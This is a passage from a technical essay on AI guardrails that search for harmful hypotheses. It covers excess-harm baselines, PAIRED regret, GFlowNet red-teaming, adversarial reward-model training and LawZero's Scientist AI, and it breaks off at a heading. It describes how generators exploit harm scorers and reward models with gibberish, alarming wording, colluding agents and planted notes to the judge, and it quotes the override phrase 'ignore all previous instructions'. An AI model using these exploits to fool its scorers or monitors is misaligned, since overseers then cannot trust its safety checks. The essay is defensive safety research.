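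The product of a hypothesis's posterior and its harm score measures how probable harm is if the agent acts, but the guardrail should depend on how much the action increases that probability. If harm is defined broadly enough, a hypothesis such as "someone in this country will die on the roads tonight" has a product close to 1, so the search selects it for almost any action. Exact posteriors and a perfect harm scorer would not prevent this, because both numbers are already correct.

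### Excess harm over doing nothing

The remedy is to measure harm against a baseline. In their 2026 paper on Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues have the guardrail compare the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer. They compare log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 when the probability is one half, positive above that and negative below. Applied to actions, the formula is

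excess = log-odds of P(harm | do(action)) − log-odds of P(harm | do(abstain))

The guardrail blocks the action if the excess reaches a threshold. If nothing the system does can affect the harm, the excess is zero. The paper's probabilities average over all hypotheses, but a developer could reward a generator for the excess under a single hypothesis h by also conditioning both terms on h.

| Case | Harm if the agent acts | Harm if it abstains | Difference | Excess log-odds |
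|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that mostly happens anyway | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Pump fault | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.399 | 6.5 |
| Pump fault, with inaction made to look safer | 0.4 | 0.000001 | 0.400 | 13.4 |
| Very rare harm made less rare | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 | 0.000001 | 6.9 |

The first case has a higher harm probability than the pump fault, but its excess is only 0.04, compared with 6.5 for the fault. The burst main has an excess of zero, so the search excludes it.

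The "do" in P(harm | do(action)) marks an intervention. Suppose operators start the emergency pumps mainly during floods. Houses then flood more often on nights when the pumps run, and an ordinary conditional probability makes the pumps look dangerous. The intervention leaves tonight's weather as it is and changes only whether the pumps start.

The theorem about the largest product still holds after the change, because its proof works for any nonnegative score. So if negative excesses count as zero, then with enough independent data, the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and excess has an excess at least as large as that of the true hypothesis.

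Contrived stories such as the sabotage plots also have a large excess, because the update causes the harm in them. The probability of harm might be 0.99 with the update and 0.001 without it, an excess of 11.5 in log-odds. These stories rank below the pump fault only because their posterior probabilities are tiny.

### Adversaries that build impossible mazes

The same loophole appears in unsupervised environment design, where one model, the adversary, builds simulated tasks such as mazes for an agent to learn from. If the adversary earns a reward whenever the agent fails, it can wall off the goal. The agent then learns nothing from failing, because no agent could solve that maze.

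Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed a method called PAIRED, which pays the adversary for the gap between two agents. The protagonist is the agent they want to train, and the antagonist is there for comparison. Both attempt every maze, and the adversary's reward is an estimate of the protagonist's regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible score:

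regret ≈ antagonist's best score over several attempts − protagonist's average score

In an unsolvable maze both agents score zero, and so does the adversary. Agents score more for reaching the goal quickly, so the adversary scores highest with the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes.

An example in the paper's appendix shows how minimising regret differs from worst-case planning. Policy A scores 0 in both environments, while policy B scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. A worst-case planner picks A because its lowest score is 0, compared with −1 for B. But A gives up 100 points in the first environment, while B never gives up more than 1, so a planner that minimises its largest regret picks B. A guardrail acts like the worst-case planner when it blocks a useful update because of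 a flood that was coming anyway.

In the maze experiments, the adversary could place up to 50 walls on a 13-by-13 grid. Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes designed by a person, including two called Labyrinth and Maze. Agents trained with PAIRED solved Labyrinth in 40% of trials and Maze in 18%. Agents trained against a failure-seeking adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random layouts solved neither. In another experiment, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once a failure-seeking adversary reached full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there, whereas PAIRED's adversary kept the task possible.

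### When the comparison agent fails too

True regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible one, which is rarely available. PAIRED uses the antagonist instead, so its estimate is only as good as the antagonist. Dennis and colleagues prove that if no model can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment. This guarantees little if the antagonist is weak. Dennis and colleagues tried to strengthen the comparison by using the best agent from a group, but the results were worse.

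When the antagonist is weak, the adversary can miss real hazards. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) tested PAIRED on mazes where the agent needs a key. The antagonist trains on the same mazes as the protagonist, so a new obstacle is unfamiliar to both. When both fail, the gap between their scores is zero and the adversary gets no reward for proposing such mazes. The trained agents did extremely poorly on test mazes that required the key. On standard mazes, PAIRED did about as well as random generation.

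*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same failure in safety problems, where both agents are unsafe in a setting where safety is hard but possible. Training a new agent to its best performance in each setting gives a better baseline but takes far more computation. For a guardrail, the equivalent mistake is overestimating the danger of doing nothing. If the estimator wrongly predicts that the pumps would stall tonight even without the update, the pump fault shows no excess harm and the search misses it.

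Other methods estimate regret from the agent's own predictions of its score. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked two such estimates on 2,500 robot-navigation levels. Neither reliably picked out the levels that the agent solved only some of the time, and the agent did much of its training on levels it had already mastered.

They also tried scoring levels by the agent's failure rate. When they allowed only levels with a reachable goal, this simple score matched the best method they tested. Without that filter it did badly, because it favoured unsolvable levels. A program can check whether a maze has a route to the goal, but a guardrail has no such check for whether a harm would have happened anyway.

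Accurate regret also has a drawback. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, show that once an agent can't reduce its largest regret any further, the adversary keeps proposing the same levels and learning stalls. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) discusses a popular alternative called "learnability", p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Learnability suits training but not a guardrail, because it is highest when an agent succeeds half the time and zero for an action that always ends in disaster.

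### Crashes that no driver could avoid

Generators of driving scenarios also need to screen out unavoidable crashes. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, describe a method called STRIVE. It first alters a recorded traffic scene until another vehicle hits the car being tested, using a learned model of traffic to keep the motion plausible. Then it keeps the other vehicles on their paths and searches for a path that would have let the car avoid the crash. If it finds none, it discards the scenario.

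STRIVE found a way for the car to avoid 82.4% of the crashes it generated when the car replayed a recorded human drive, and 86.8% when a rule-based planner chose the car's path. Crashes in which the car was hit from behind were the most likely to be unavoidable, often because the following driver was at fault.

Whether a crash looks avoidable depends on which alternative actions the search includes. The rule-based planner could not change lanes, and in most of the head-on and rear-end scenarios used to tune it, it crashed under every setting the researchers tried. If they had looked for alternatives only among the planner's other settings, they would have dismissed these crashes as unavoidable and missed this flaw.

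*FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) applies the correction during training. It uses recorded drives to estimate the car's "largest feasible region", which contains all situations in which the car could keep a safe distance from other vehicles. Training rewards the attacking vehicle for threatening the car only while the car is inside this region. Otherwise, training pushes the attacker to give the car a way out.

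In one simulated town, this cut the collision rate from 37.5% to 5.0%. The "infeasible ratio", a measure of how often the car had no safe option, fell only from 35.56% to 31.10%. A fixed deduction from the reward worked less well, with a collision rate of 11.25% and an infeasible ratio of 34.92%. The lower collision rate is hard to interpret because some of the crashes that no longer happened may have been avoidable, and a test should keep avoidable crashes. Chen and colleagues also report that the estimated region is unstable, mainly because they had too little data.

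*SaFeR* (2026) uses the same kind of region. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) applies a much simpler test, counting a crash as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the car had 5 metres of space to one side or enough clear road to stop. At 20 metres per second, stopping takes about 32 metres under the paper's assumptions. The paper treats a positive result as only weak evidence of a flaw that developers could correct.

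An escape can also be unrealistically good, because a search with access to the attacker's whole path can make the car swerve before the attacker has done anything unusual. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by keeping the car on its original path until the attack has begun and a reaction delay has passed. It also finalises the attack before computing the car's response, because when both are optimised together, the car's safety objective can push the attacker away and cancel the attack.

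### Exploiting the baseline

A generator rewarded for excess harm can increase it by making the action look more dangerous or by making inaction look safer. In the table's third row, cutting the risk of inaction from 0.001 to 0.000001 doubles the excess, although the difference in risk hardly changes. The generator can therefore raise its reward by using hindsight to add an engineer who would certainly have found the fault the next morning if the agent had waited.

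Bengio and colleagues restrict probabilities to a range from ε to 1 − ε before taking log-odds, to avoid infinite values. This also limits the exploit. When ε is 0.001, the second and third rows both have an excess of 6.5. But then the guardrail can't detect an action that raises the risk of a catastrophe from one in a billion to one in 2,000.

The plain difference between the two probabilities is probably a better reward for the generator. Once the probability of harm under inaction is down to 0.001, lowering it further can add at most 0.001 to the reward. The difference also never exceeds 1, so the earlier cap on how often a sampler returns implausible hypotheses still applies. The guardrail could keep log-odds for its final decision, where small changes in the risk of a catastrophe matter more.

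Both probabilities must also describe the same world. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that PAIRED's adversary and antagonist learned to collude, because the adversary gains by helping the antagonist instead of setting both agents a fair task. In the published robot experiments, both agents receive the same forces. A guardrail could similarly fix the hypothesis first, then score the same text twice, with and without the action. This might also cancel some of the scorer's errors, if frightening words raise both scores.

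A bad baseline can't be corrected directly from experience, because whether the guardrail allows or blocks the update, nobody sees what would have happened tonight under the other decision.

Bengio and colleagues point out that small excesses can also accumulate. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and an agent takes 100 actions that each add 0.09. If the excesses add up, the probability of harm rises from 0.001 to 0.89 without any action reaching the threshold, because each action is compared with the situation that earlier actions created. The paper therefore also limits how much the whole sequence can raise the probability of harm above that of always abstaining, and suggests giving each step a share of that total.

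The definition also assumes that abstaining is the cautious choice, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where it isn't need separate analysis. Suppose a river is rising, and the town will flood with probability 0.9 if the agent does nothing but only 0.2 if it starts the emergency pumps. A guardrail that blocks any action with a risk of 0.1 or more would block the pumps and leave the risk at 0.9. One that uses the excess risk over inaction would allow them, because they make harm less likely than inaction does.

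But it would also allow a useless plan to divert the river that leaves the risk at 0.9, because the excess is zero. Measured against starting the pumps, the diversion has an excess of 3.6. The safest available option is a better baseline in an emergency, but someone has to find it, and if the search misses the pumps, the guardrail will still approve the diversion. For agents, the paper calls for a conservative default action or policy. The town could choose one in advance, such as starting the pumps whenever the river passes a certain height, and have the guardrail compare every proposal with it.

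## Why training is unstable, with a fixed scorer and with one that learns

A reward determines what a perfectly trained generator would return, but real training may never produce such a generator. Even with a fixed harm scorer, training can stall, or the generator can collapse onto a few hypotheses. If the scorer also learns from the generator's output, the reward changes while the generator is still adapting to it.

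### The constant inside the loss

GFlowNets that write text usually train on the trajectory-balance loss. For a text y with reward R(y), which the generator writes with probability q(y), the loss is

loss(y) = (log Z + log q(y) − log R(y))²

Here Z is the learned estimate of the total reward, and the loss is zero for every text only when q(y) = R(y)/Z.

A wrong estimate of Z can disturb a generator that is already perfect. In the water-pump example, with posterior times score as the reward, the true Z is about 0.035, and a perfect generator proposes the pump fault 68% of the time. If the estimate of Z is still 1, the error for the pump fault is log 1 + log 0.68 − log 0.024, or about 3.3, and it is the same for every other hypothesis. Each update then lowers the probability of the hypothesis just proposed, whereas an estimate that is too low makes each update raise that probability.

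These pushes cancel out when averaged over many of the generator's own draws. But Kwon and colleagues trained on batches of only 12 texts, so a lot of noise remains. Four of the 12 also came from a store of earlier high-reward texts, and the pushes on those don't cancel. While the estimate is too low, training keeps making the stored texts more probable even if they are already too frequent, which is one way a generator could collapse onto a few outputs.

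The starting value of Z matters too. In a separate test, Kwon and colleagues trained a GFlowNet to assemble molecules from ten fragments, which allows about ten billion combinations. Training failed when the estimate started at 0 and worked when it started at 10.

### Comparing two texts at a time

Kwon and colleagues' method, Stable-GFlowNet, removes the constant by comparing pairs of texts:

loss(y₁, y₂) = (log(q(y₁)/q(y₂)) − log(R(y₁)/R(y₂)))²

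Z cancels because it is the same for both texts. If f(y) = log q(y) − log R(y) is the log error for one text, this loss is (f(y₁) − f(y₂))². Its average over independent pairs is twice the variance of f. The variance is zero only if f is the same for every text the generator can write, which again means that q is proportional to R. The new loss therefore has the same optimum as the old one.

It also has the same problem with hypotheses that the generator has stopped proposing, in that errors on them barely raise the average loss. Suppose the pump fault has dropped to one draw in a million, while the other hypotheses keep the right proportions among themselves. The fault's log error then differs from all the others by about 14.6, but the average loss is only about 0.0004, so a developer watching the loss would think training was nearly finished.

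Comparing pairs also combines the noise in two rewards. In red teaming, the same prompt can get a different score each time because the chatbot's answers vary. Stable-GFlowNet therefore ignores any pair whose log rewards differ by less than a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it compares two texts only if one reward is at least 1.65 times the other. Training would never compare hypotheses scoring 0.40 and 0.45 directly, but it could compare each with one scoring 0.9. The optimum stays the same as long as a chain of comparisons connects every text to every other. When Kwon and colleagues raised the threshold to 7, which broke the chains within each batch, the number of distinct attacks fell sharply.

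A harm scorer that reads only the hypothesis can give the same text the same score every time, so a guardrail may have less of this noise. But the plausibility estimate could add noise again. In the Scientist AI design, the Predictor can calculate a probability by averaging over a small random sample of explanations, and a different sample would give a slightly different result.

### When gibberish is the optimum

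The toxicity classifier in these experiments gave gibberish scores of about 0.2 to 0.3. That is low for an attack, but there is far more gibberish than meaningful text. If a million gibberish strings each score 0.25 and a thousand working attacks each score 0.95, a sampler that draws strings exactly in proportion to their scores returns gibberish 99.6% of the time. Kwon and colleagues describe gibberish as a local optimum where training gets stuck. With numbers like these, though, the training objective itself favors gibberish, so a more stable training method would only produce it more reliably.

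Their remedy is to change the reward. A fixed reference model gives a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt, and the prompt gets no reward if the average log probability of its seven least likely tokens falls below a threshold. This doesn't penalise length, as a cutoff on the whole prompt's probability would. Averaging over seven tokens also allows for an unusual name, which a cutoff on the single least likely token would exclude. This matters for hypotheses about real equipment, which may have to mention a part number.

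The table gives the number of distinct successful attacks for each combination of reward and loss, without the pruning of similar pairs.

| Reward | Trajectory balance | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score alone | 0 | 0 |
| Score × reference probability | 14 | 20 |
| Score, with a minimum log probability for the whole prompt | 65 | 78 |
| Score, with a cutoff on the seven least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

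In the main comparison, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 1,024 prompts to attack a chatbot of the same size. Averaged over three runs, the full method found 134 distinct attacks, compared with about 17 for an ordinary GFlowNet. Their success rates were almost equal, at 93% and 94%. Ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded with 92% of its prompts but found only three distinct attacks.

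The ablations suggest that the reward accounts for most of the improvement. Changing only the reward, from the ordinary GFlowNet's score × reference probability to the token cutoff, raises the count from 14 to 67. The pairwise loss then raises it to 108, and pruning to 121. (The full method's 134 comes from separate runs.)

The gain from the new loss came from dropping the learned constant, log Z, rather than from comparing pairs, although the pruning step does need pairs. Kwon and colleagues found 106 and 110 attacks when they replaced log Z with the batch's mean or median log error, with the sign reversed. The size of the overall gain depends on how one counts distinct attacks. With another clustering method, the full method had 81 and the ordinary GFlowNet had 18 in a single run.

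Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that none of this corrects the classifier's biases. A second classifier, ShieldGemma, also rated about 94% of the attacks as successful, so most of them were not exploiting a quirk of the first. But the two classifiers may make the same mistakes. The token cutoff also would not prevent the sabotage plots, because they are fluent.

A fixed scorer's mistakes don't change, so the generator can exploit them throughout training. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model raised the success rate of meaningless answers from about 1% to 100%.

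### Letting the scorer learn

The obvious response is to correct the scorer using what the generator finds. In the water-pump example, the generator proposes the alarmingly worded maintenance, an engineer labels it harmless, and the scorer is retrained with this label. Frightening words now raise the score less, so training shifts the generator towards other texts that score too highly, perhaps vague threats. If all goes well, each round removes one exploit until only real hazards score highly.

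The two models can also go round in circles. A very small game shows how. Let g measure how much the generator relies on alarming words, with 0 as the normal amount, and let s be the undeserved harm score that these words earn. The generator's undeserved reward is g × s. At each step, the generator adjusts g to increase this product and the scorer adjusts s to reduce it. With a step size of 0.1,

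- new g = g + 0.1 × s
- new s = s − 0.1 × g

The game is at rest only when g and s are both 0. If training starts at g = 1 and s = 0, the generator uses too many alarming words and the scorer treats them correctly. The harmless finds are full of alarming words, so the scorer marks those words down and s becomes negative. The generator then cuts back on alarming words so far that its language becomes unusually bland. The harmless finds are now bland too, so the scorer marks down bland language, and using alarming words raises the generator's score again.

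If both players move at the same time, each step multiplies their squared distance from equilibrium, g² + s², by 1.01. After 100 steps they have circled the equilibrium a little more than one and a half times and are 64% further from it than at the start. Smaller steps only slow this down. After 1,000 steps of size 0.01, the players are 5% further away.

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) studies essentially this game as the simplest case of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one model learns to produce images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The paper proves that when both players update at the same time, they move away from equilibrium at any learning rate. When the players took turns, training circled the equilibrium without getting closer, and giving them different learning rates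 didn't help.

A penalty on the discriminator's slope, which measures how sharply its output changes with its input, did help. In the small game, this means subtracting a fraction of s at every step:

new s = s − 0.1 × g − 0.05 × s

After 100 steps, the players are then 0.14 from equilibrium instead of 1.64. Mescheder and colleagues prove that penalties of this kind also make larger GANs converge if training starts close enough to equilibrium and meets certain conditions. They used these penalties to train generators of high-resolution images.

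A harm scorer needs a different remedy because it must still separate dangerous hypotheses from harmless ones at the end of training. A strong enough penalty would flatten its scores and erase that distinction. Flattening does no damage in a GAN once the generator is perfect, because the discriminator can no longer distinguish real samples from generated ones.

The correct harm score for a hypothesis, however, is fixed, because whether the hypothesis would mean harm if true does not depend on how often the generator proposes it. The scorer in the small game cycles because it reacts only to the latest finds. Older labelled examples showing that alarming words deserve no extra credit would pull s back towards 0 at every step, as the penalty does. A scorer that kept all its labels and had enough capacity to fit them should not cycle.

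### False finds can bury a real hazard

Cycling wastes computation, but overcorrection can make a guardrail miss a disaster. Suppose the generator produces 1,000 hypotheses about chlorine in the town's water. In 990 of them, the chlorine is part of routine disinfection. In the other ten, the update misreads a sensor and releases a dangerous dose. If the scorer can't tell these cases apart, the score that best fits the labels is 0.01 for all 1,000.

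If a dangerous dose has a posterior of 0.05 and a true harm probability of 0.9, the product of the two is 0.045, which would rank the dose ahead of the pump fault. If the harm scorer gives it 0.01 instead of 0.9, the product is 0.0005, and the search is unlikely to return it.

Training against a harm-seeking generator exposes the scorer's false alarms but not the hazards it misses. When the scorer overrates a text, the generator is rewarded for proposing it, and someone eventually labels it. When the scorer underrates a text, the generator earns little reward from it and stops proposing it, so nobody labels that text.

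If the generator learns to propose only real hazards, all the new labels will be "harmful". A scorer trained only on these labels could learn to call everything harmful, and the false finds would return.

The closest practical test of such corrections used reward models for chatbots. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write bad answers that a reward model would rate highly. They added about 1,000 of these answers to the original training data, always as the worse answer of a pair, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, they could no longer produce such answers with this method.

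Adding more than about 1,000 of the discovered bad answers to the reward model's training data worsened the chatbots trained with it. Bukharin and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the added answers were too similar to one another. This is consistent with the scorer marking down good answers that resemble the bad ones, but they did not test for that.

At the recommended dose, the reward model showed little sign of damage. Its overall accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, with a gain of about three points on difficult chats and a loss of about one on easy ones. However, a broad benchmark's average would hardly change if the model had lost the ability to judge one narrow area, which is the kind of damage that would matter for the chlorine.

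### Who labels the finds

Bukharin and colleagues used a second reward model instead of paid labelers to label the training examples. They kept an answer if the first model scored it above average and the two models' scores differed by an unusually large amount. To check the method, they had people judge the answers it found for three leading reward models. These judges confirmed 79% to 100% of the attacks, depending on the model.

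This worked because nearly all the finds were bad. One reward model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the question, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation. But a harm-seeking generator should sometimes find a real hazard, so treating every find as an error would train the scorer to give low scores to the hazards the search is meant to find.

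Disagreement between scorers is also a poor guide to the quality of ordinary answers. In a test that used a trusted reward model as the standard, its correlation with quality was −0.05 for normal answers and −0.70 for the attacking model's answers. Applying the rule to harm scores could make them worse. In the earlier example of five scorers, only the one trained on engineering records gave the pump fault a substantial score. If the developer were correcting that scorer and used one of the others for comparison, the fault could count as a false find, and retraining would remove the only informed estimate. The rule also misses any error that all the scorers share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge.

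A language model judge used in place of the second scorer can fail to confirm attacks that people confirm. For one of the three reward models, people confirmed 83% of the attacks, while Llama 405B confirmed 24%. Bukharin and colleagues note that the attacks may fool these judges too.

People who label hypotheses for harm have to assume that each one is true, but a busy engineer shown a plot to poison the water may mark it as nonsense. Recording that answer as "harmless" would teach the scorer that poisoning the water is safe. Each hypothesis therefore needs two labels, one for how harmful it would be if true and one for how believable it is.

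### Searching for another model's mistakes

Training two models together is easier if only one of them has a reward that changes during training. *Adaptive Teachers for Amortized Samplers* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) uses this arrangement to find what a GFlowNet has missed. The "Student" is an ordinary GFlowNet with a fixed reward. A second GFlowNet, the "Teacher", is rewarded for proposing objects on which the Student's loss is high, so its reward changes as the Student learns. The Student trains partly on these proposals.

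The Teacher's reward changes as the Student improves, but the Student's target never depends on the Teacher. A bad Teacher can therefore waste training steps without changing what counts as a correct answer. Kim and colleagues prove that joint training has a fixed point at which the Student samples exactly in proportion to its reward, but they don't prove that training will reach it.

The Teacher addresses the blind spot described earlier, in which the pump fault had dropped to one draw in a million. With the correct Z, the Student's squared log error is about 180 for the fault and about 1.3 for every other hypothesis. Kim and colleagues also multiply the error by 20 when the Student proposes something too rarely, because missing an object is worse than repeating one. A Teacher would therefore be strongly rewarded for proposing the fault. It still has to come across something similar first,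 but unlike a store of old samples, it can generalise to objects that neither model has proposed.

The Teacher's moving target makes training harder. Kim and colleagues address this by mixing proposals from the Student, the Teacher and a store of past samples. They also use a local search that takes a proposal apart and rebuilds it, which helps the Teacher keep up with small changes in the Student's errors. They report better coverage on an artificial exploration problem, two continuous sampling tasks and four biochemical design tasks. All of these had fixed rewards, so the results support using a Teacher to explore but provide little evidence about a harm scorer that learns.

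A guardrail could use the same arrangement in the other direction and reward a second generator for finding hypotheses that the scorer *underrates*. This would help with the hazards that a harm-seeking generator abandons, but it needs an independent source of harm labels, because the scorer's underestimates can't be detected from its own output.

### Rounds, old finds and slower updates

The simplest way to stabilise the pair is to freeze the scorer while the generator trains, then freeze the generator while the scorer retrains. The generator has a fixed reward within each round, so the methods in Stable-GFlowNet apply. Bukharin and colleagues alternated in this way to train their reward models. Chatbots trained with the corrected models kept improving for two to three times as many steps before their quality fell. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

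Freezing the scorer during each round does not by itself prevent cycles. If the scorer retrains only on the latest round's finds, it can lose what it learned in earlier rounds, and the generator can then return to an old exploit. Bukharin and colleagues avoided this by keeping the original data and all earlier finds in every round. Their stopping rule is still limited, because when one attack method fails after two rounds, a different one might succeed.

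When the generator also trains on old finds, the developer has to rescore the whole store of high-reward texts after every round, because each text is stored with the reward it had when it was found. If the alarming maintenance entered the store with a score of 0.95 and the corrected scorer now gives it 0.05, a generator that trains on the stored reward will keep learning to propose it.

The old finds kept for the scorer should include confirmed hazards as well as exploits, preferably in closely matched pairs such as a routine disinfection and a dangerous overdose. The developer should keep some of the hazards out of training and use them as a test. If the scorer rates these lower after a round of training, it has overcorrected, and the developer can return to the previous version. The test can only cover kinds of hazard that someone has thought of. But it checks whether the scorer underrates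 real hazards, an error the generator will never reveal because it searches for high scores.

Updating the scorer more slowly is a weaker remedy. In the small game, the players still spiral outwards, and in practice the generator has more time to exploit each of the scorer's mistakes. The main advantage of slower updates is that a few bad labels do less damage.

If the generator's reward could directly change the plausibility estimator's parameters, training could increase the reward by making frightening stories *seem* more probable. To prevent this, the developer should also treat the estimator's output as a fixed number when updating the generator, so that no gradient (the signal that determines how parameters change) passes from the reward to the estimator. The generator may still influence the estimator indirectly, by affecting which questions the estimator trains on.

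### Training without regard to consequences

LawZero, the non-profit that develops Scientist AI, has a rule that is relevant to this indirect route. Bengio and colleagues require "consequence invariance", which means that nothing in the Predictor's training may reward, penalise or select a version of the Predictor because of what would happen if people used its answers. The rule also covers the choice between saved versions at the end of training.

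The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences. Training can penalise it for giving the wrong probability that an update will stall the pumps, but not for an answer that leads the town to install the update. This restriction is meant to keep training from producing a Predictor that distorts its answers to bring about a preferred outcome.

The formal version of the rule involves relabelling future events. A permitted relabelling doesn't change past events and preserves all prior probabilities, such as swapping heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin. Training satisfies the rule if it would treat the relabelled Predictor exactly as it treats the original. A training signal that favoured heads would fail, because the swap would turn it into a signal that favoured tails.

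Bengio and colleagues illustrate what this prevents with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where the Predictor's published forecast affects the odds. Swapping up and down is a permitted relabelling. A Predictor that respects this symmetry cannot steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because any pull towards +5 must be mirrored by a pull towards −5. It could still steer the number towards 0, which the swap leaves unchanged, so the protection depends on which symmetries are available.

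Rewarding a harm-seeking generator for predicted harm does not by itself break the rule, because the rule applies to the Predictor. The problem arises when what the generator finds determines which questions the Predictor trains on. A developer might reasonably want to choose the questions this way, because a guardrail most needs accurate answers about dangerous actions.

With an ideal Predictor, the choice of questions would make no difference. The training loss is a weighted average over questions, and the exact posterior makes every term zero. It therefore remains the optimum however the questions are weighted, as long as each has some weight.

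When a model lacks the capacity to fit every question, the weights determine where its errors fall. Suppose it cannot distinguish two questions, and the correct answers are 0.30 for a dangerous pump failure and 0.02 for a harmless delay. Under squared error, its best single answer is the weighted average of the two. With equal weights, it answers 0.16 to both, an error of 0.14 on each. If the dangerous question gets 90% of the weight, the answer becomes 0.272, so the error on the dangerous question falls to 0.028 and the error on the harmless one rises to 0.252.

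Even in a guardrail, neglecting harmless questions can eventually distort the plausibility estimates used to reject contrived stories, because the posterior of every hypothesis depends on how well it explains ordinary evidence.

Bengio and colleagues require training to give a minimum share of its weight to safety-relevant questions. They also require the weights to stay the same under relabelling, and choosing questions by predicted harm can violate this. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two pumps restarts first, and only pump A's restart could cause a flood. A harm-seeking generator will raise many more questions about A than about B. Swapping the sides of the coin turns the questions about A into questions about B, which have less weight, so the weights are not invariant. The developer could restore the balance by asking about B equally often, but half the questions would then be about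 a harmless event. In realistic cases, even identifying the matching questions would be hard, and Bengio and colleagues say that invariant training is difficult to test or certify from the outside.

If the Predictor's own harm estimates decide which questions it trains on, it gets little training on the dangers it underestimates, so those errors last longest. The harm scorer has the same weakness. It is safer to fix the mix of questions before training and choose them by subject. Bengio and colleagues define the safety questions this way, including every question whose answer could affect the probability of harm, however low the Predictor currently estimates that probability to be.

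The generator's hypotheses also must not enter the Predictor's dataset as facts. Proposing a poisoning plot 10,000 times is not evidence that anyone is planning one. Under LawZero's rule, even real incidents after deployment can't feed back into the current training run, but they can enter the dataset for a later run as ordinary records of what happened.

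## Checking a hypothesis before it counts

No training method described so far guarantees that a generator will propose only real hazards. LawZero argues that this guarantee is unnecessary if a separate estimator checks every hypothesis before the guardrail acts on it, because a bad hypothesis then wastes only the computation needed to reject it.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues hold only the estimator to a high standard of neutrality. They think the generator can sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments without causing harm, because those arguments have no effect until the estimator approves them. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier uses input from a powerful but untrusted prover.

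### How LawZero divides the work

In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, the Explainer is the generator and the Predictor is the estimator. Given a question such as "Will the update stall the pumps?", the Explainer picks a few statements that might be relevant to the answer, such as "The new pressure controller has never run on the older pumps", and can arrange them in a chain or a network. The Predictor estimates how probable each statement is, and how probable a stall would be if the statement were true and if it were false. The system can repeat this with several sets of statements and average the results. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* likens the Explainer to a scientist proposing a theory.

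The design should also make one of the exploits described earlier less effective, the note saying that reviewers have already given a hypothesis the highest harm rating. The Predictor's training data separate facts from claims, so the Predictor should treat the note to the judge only as evidence that somebody wrote it. LawZero expects it to treat "ignore all previous instructions" the same way, though it says this needs more study.

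The main protection against bad arguments is consistency. For any statement z and conclusion y,

P(y) = P(z) × P(y | z) + P(not z) × P(y | not z)

Suppose the Explainer offers "Installing the update requires a restart" as a reason to expect a stall. The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.9, but puts the chance of a stall at 0.05 whether or not the statement is true. The formula then gives 0.05 for the chance of a stall. If the Predictor's direct estimate is 0.6, training penalises the mismatch. Bengio and colleagues conclude that a rationale that sounds plausible without supporting its conclusion must violate consistency.

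Consistent probabilities can still be wrong. If the Predictor assigns a stall a probability of 0.66 with a restart and 0.06 without one, the formula gives exactly 0.6. The argument passes even if the pumps are sound and restarts never damage them.

The formula holds for every possible z, so a perfectly consistent Predictor would reach the same answer whichever statements the Explainer picked. The Explainer is useful only because real Predictors are inconsistent, but this inconsistency also makes it dangerous, because a generator rewarded for harm would learn to pick the statements that push the answer up.

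Nobody has yet shown this design working at scale. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements and argue that a system meeting them would be accurate and safe, but they give no algorithm for separating facts from claims, and they leave some key assumptions about language for experiments to test. Their safety theorem doesn't cover the kinds of problem a harm-seeking generator would look for: mistakes caused by too little data or computation, questions written to mislead the Predictor, and hazards that would go undetected even with the exact posterior.

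### When an untrusted prover is safe

Suppose a prover claims that 8,633 is not prime and offers the factors 89 and 97. Anyone can multiply them and see that the claim is true. If the number were prime, no such pair would exist, so a verifier that multiplies correctly would reject any pair a dishonest prover sent, however brilliant the prover was.

Learned estimators have a weaker kind of reliability. A Predictor can be confident on a question where the exact posterior is not, and Bengio and colleagues call it epistemically cautious if the share of such questions shrinks to zero with enough training. That share depends on who chooses the questions. If the Predictor is confidently wrong about one question in a million, people asking ordinary questions will rarely notice. A generator that tries a million random hypotheses has a 63% chance of hitting at least one such error, and a trained generator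 has a higher chance. An untrusted generator is therefore harmless only if the estimator is reliable on the hypotheses the generator selects.

Prover-verifier games are meant to train that reliability into the verifier. The prover learns to convince the verifier, and the verifier learns to judge correctly, partly from the prover's most convincing attempts. This works best when the right answers are known, as in arithmetic, but the verifier has no such answers to learn from for an update that nobody has installed.

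### What prover-estimator debate proves

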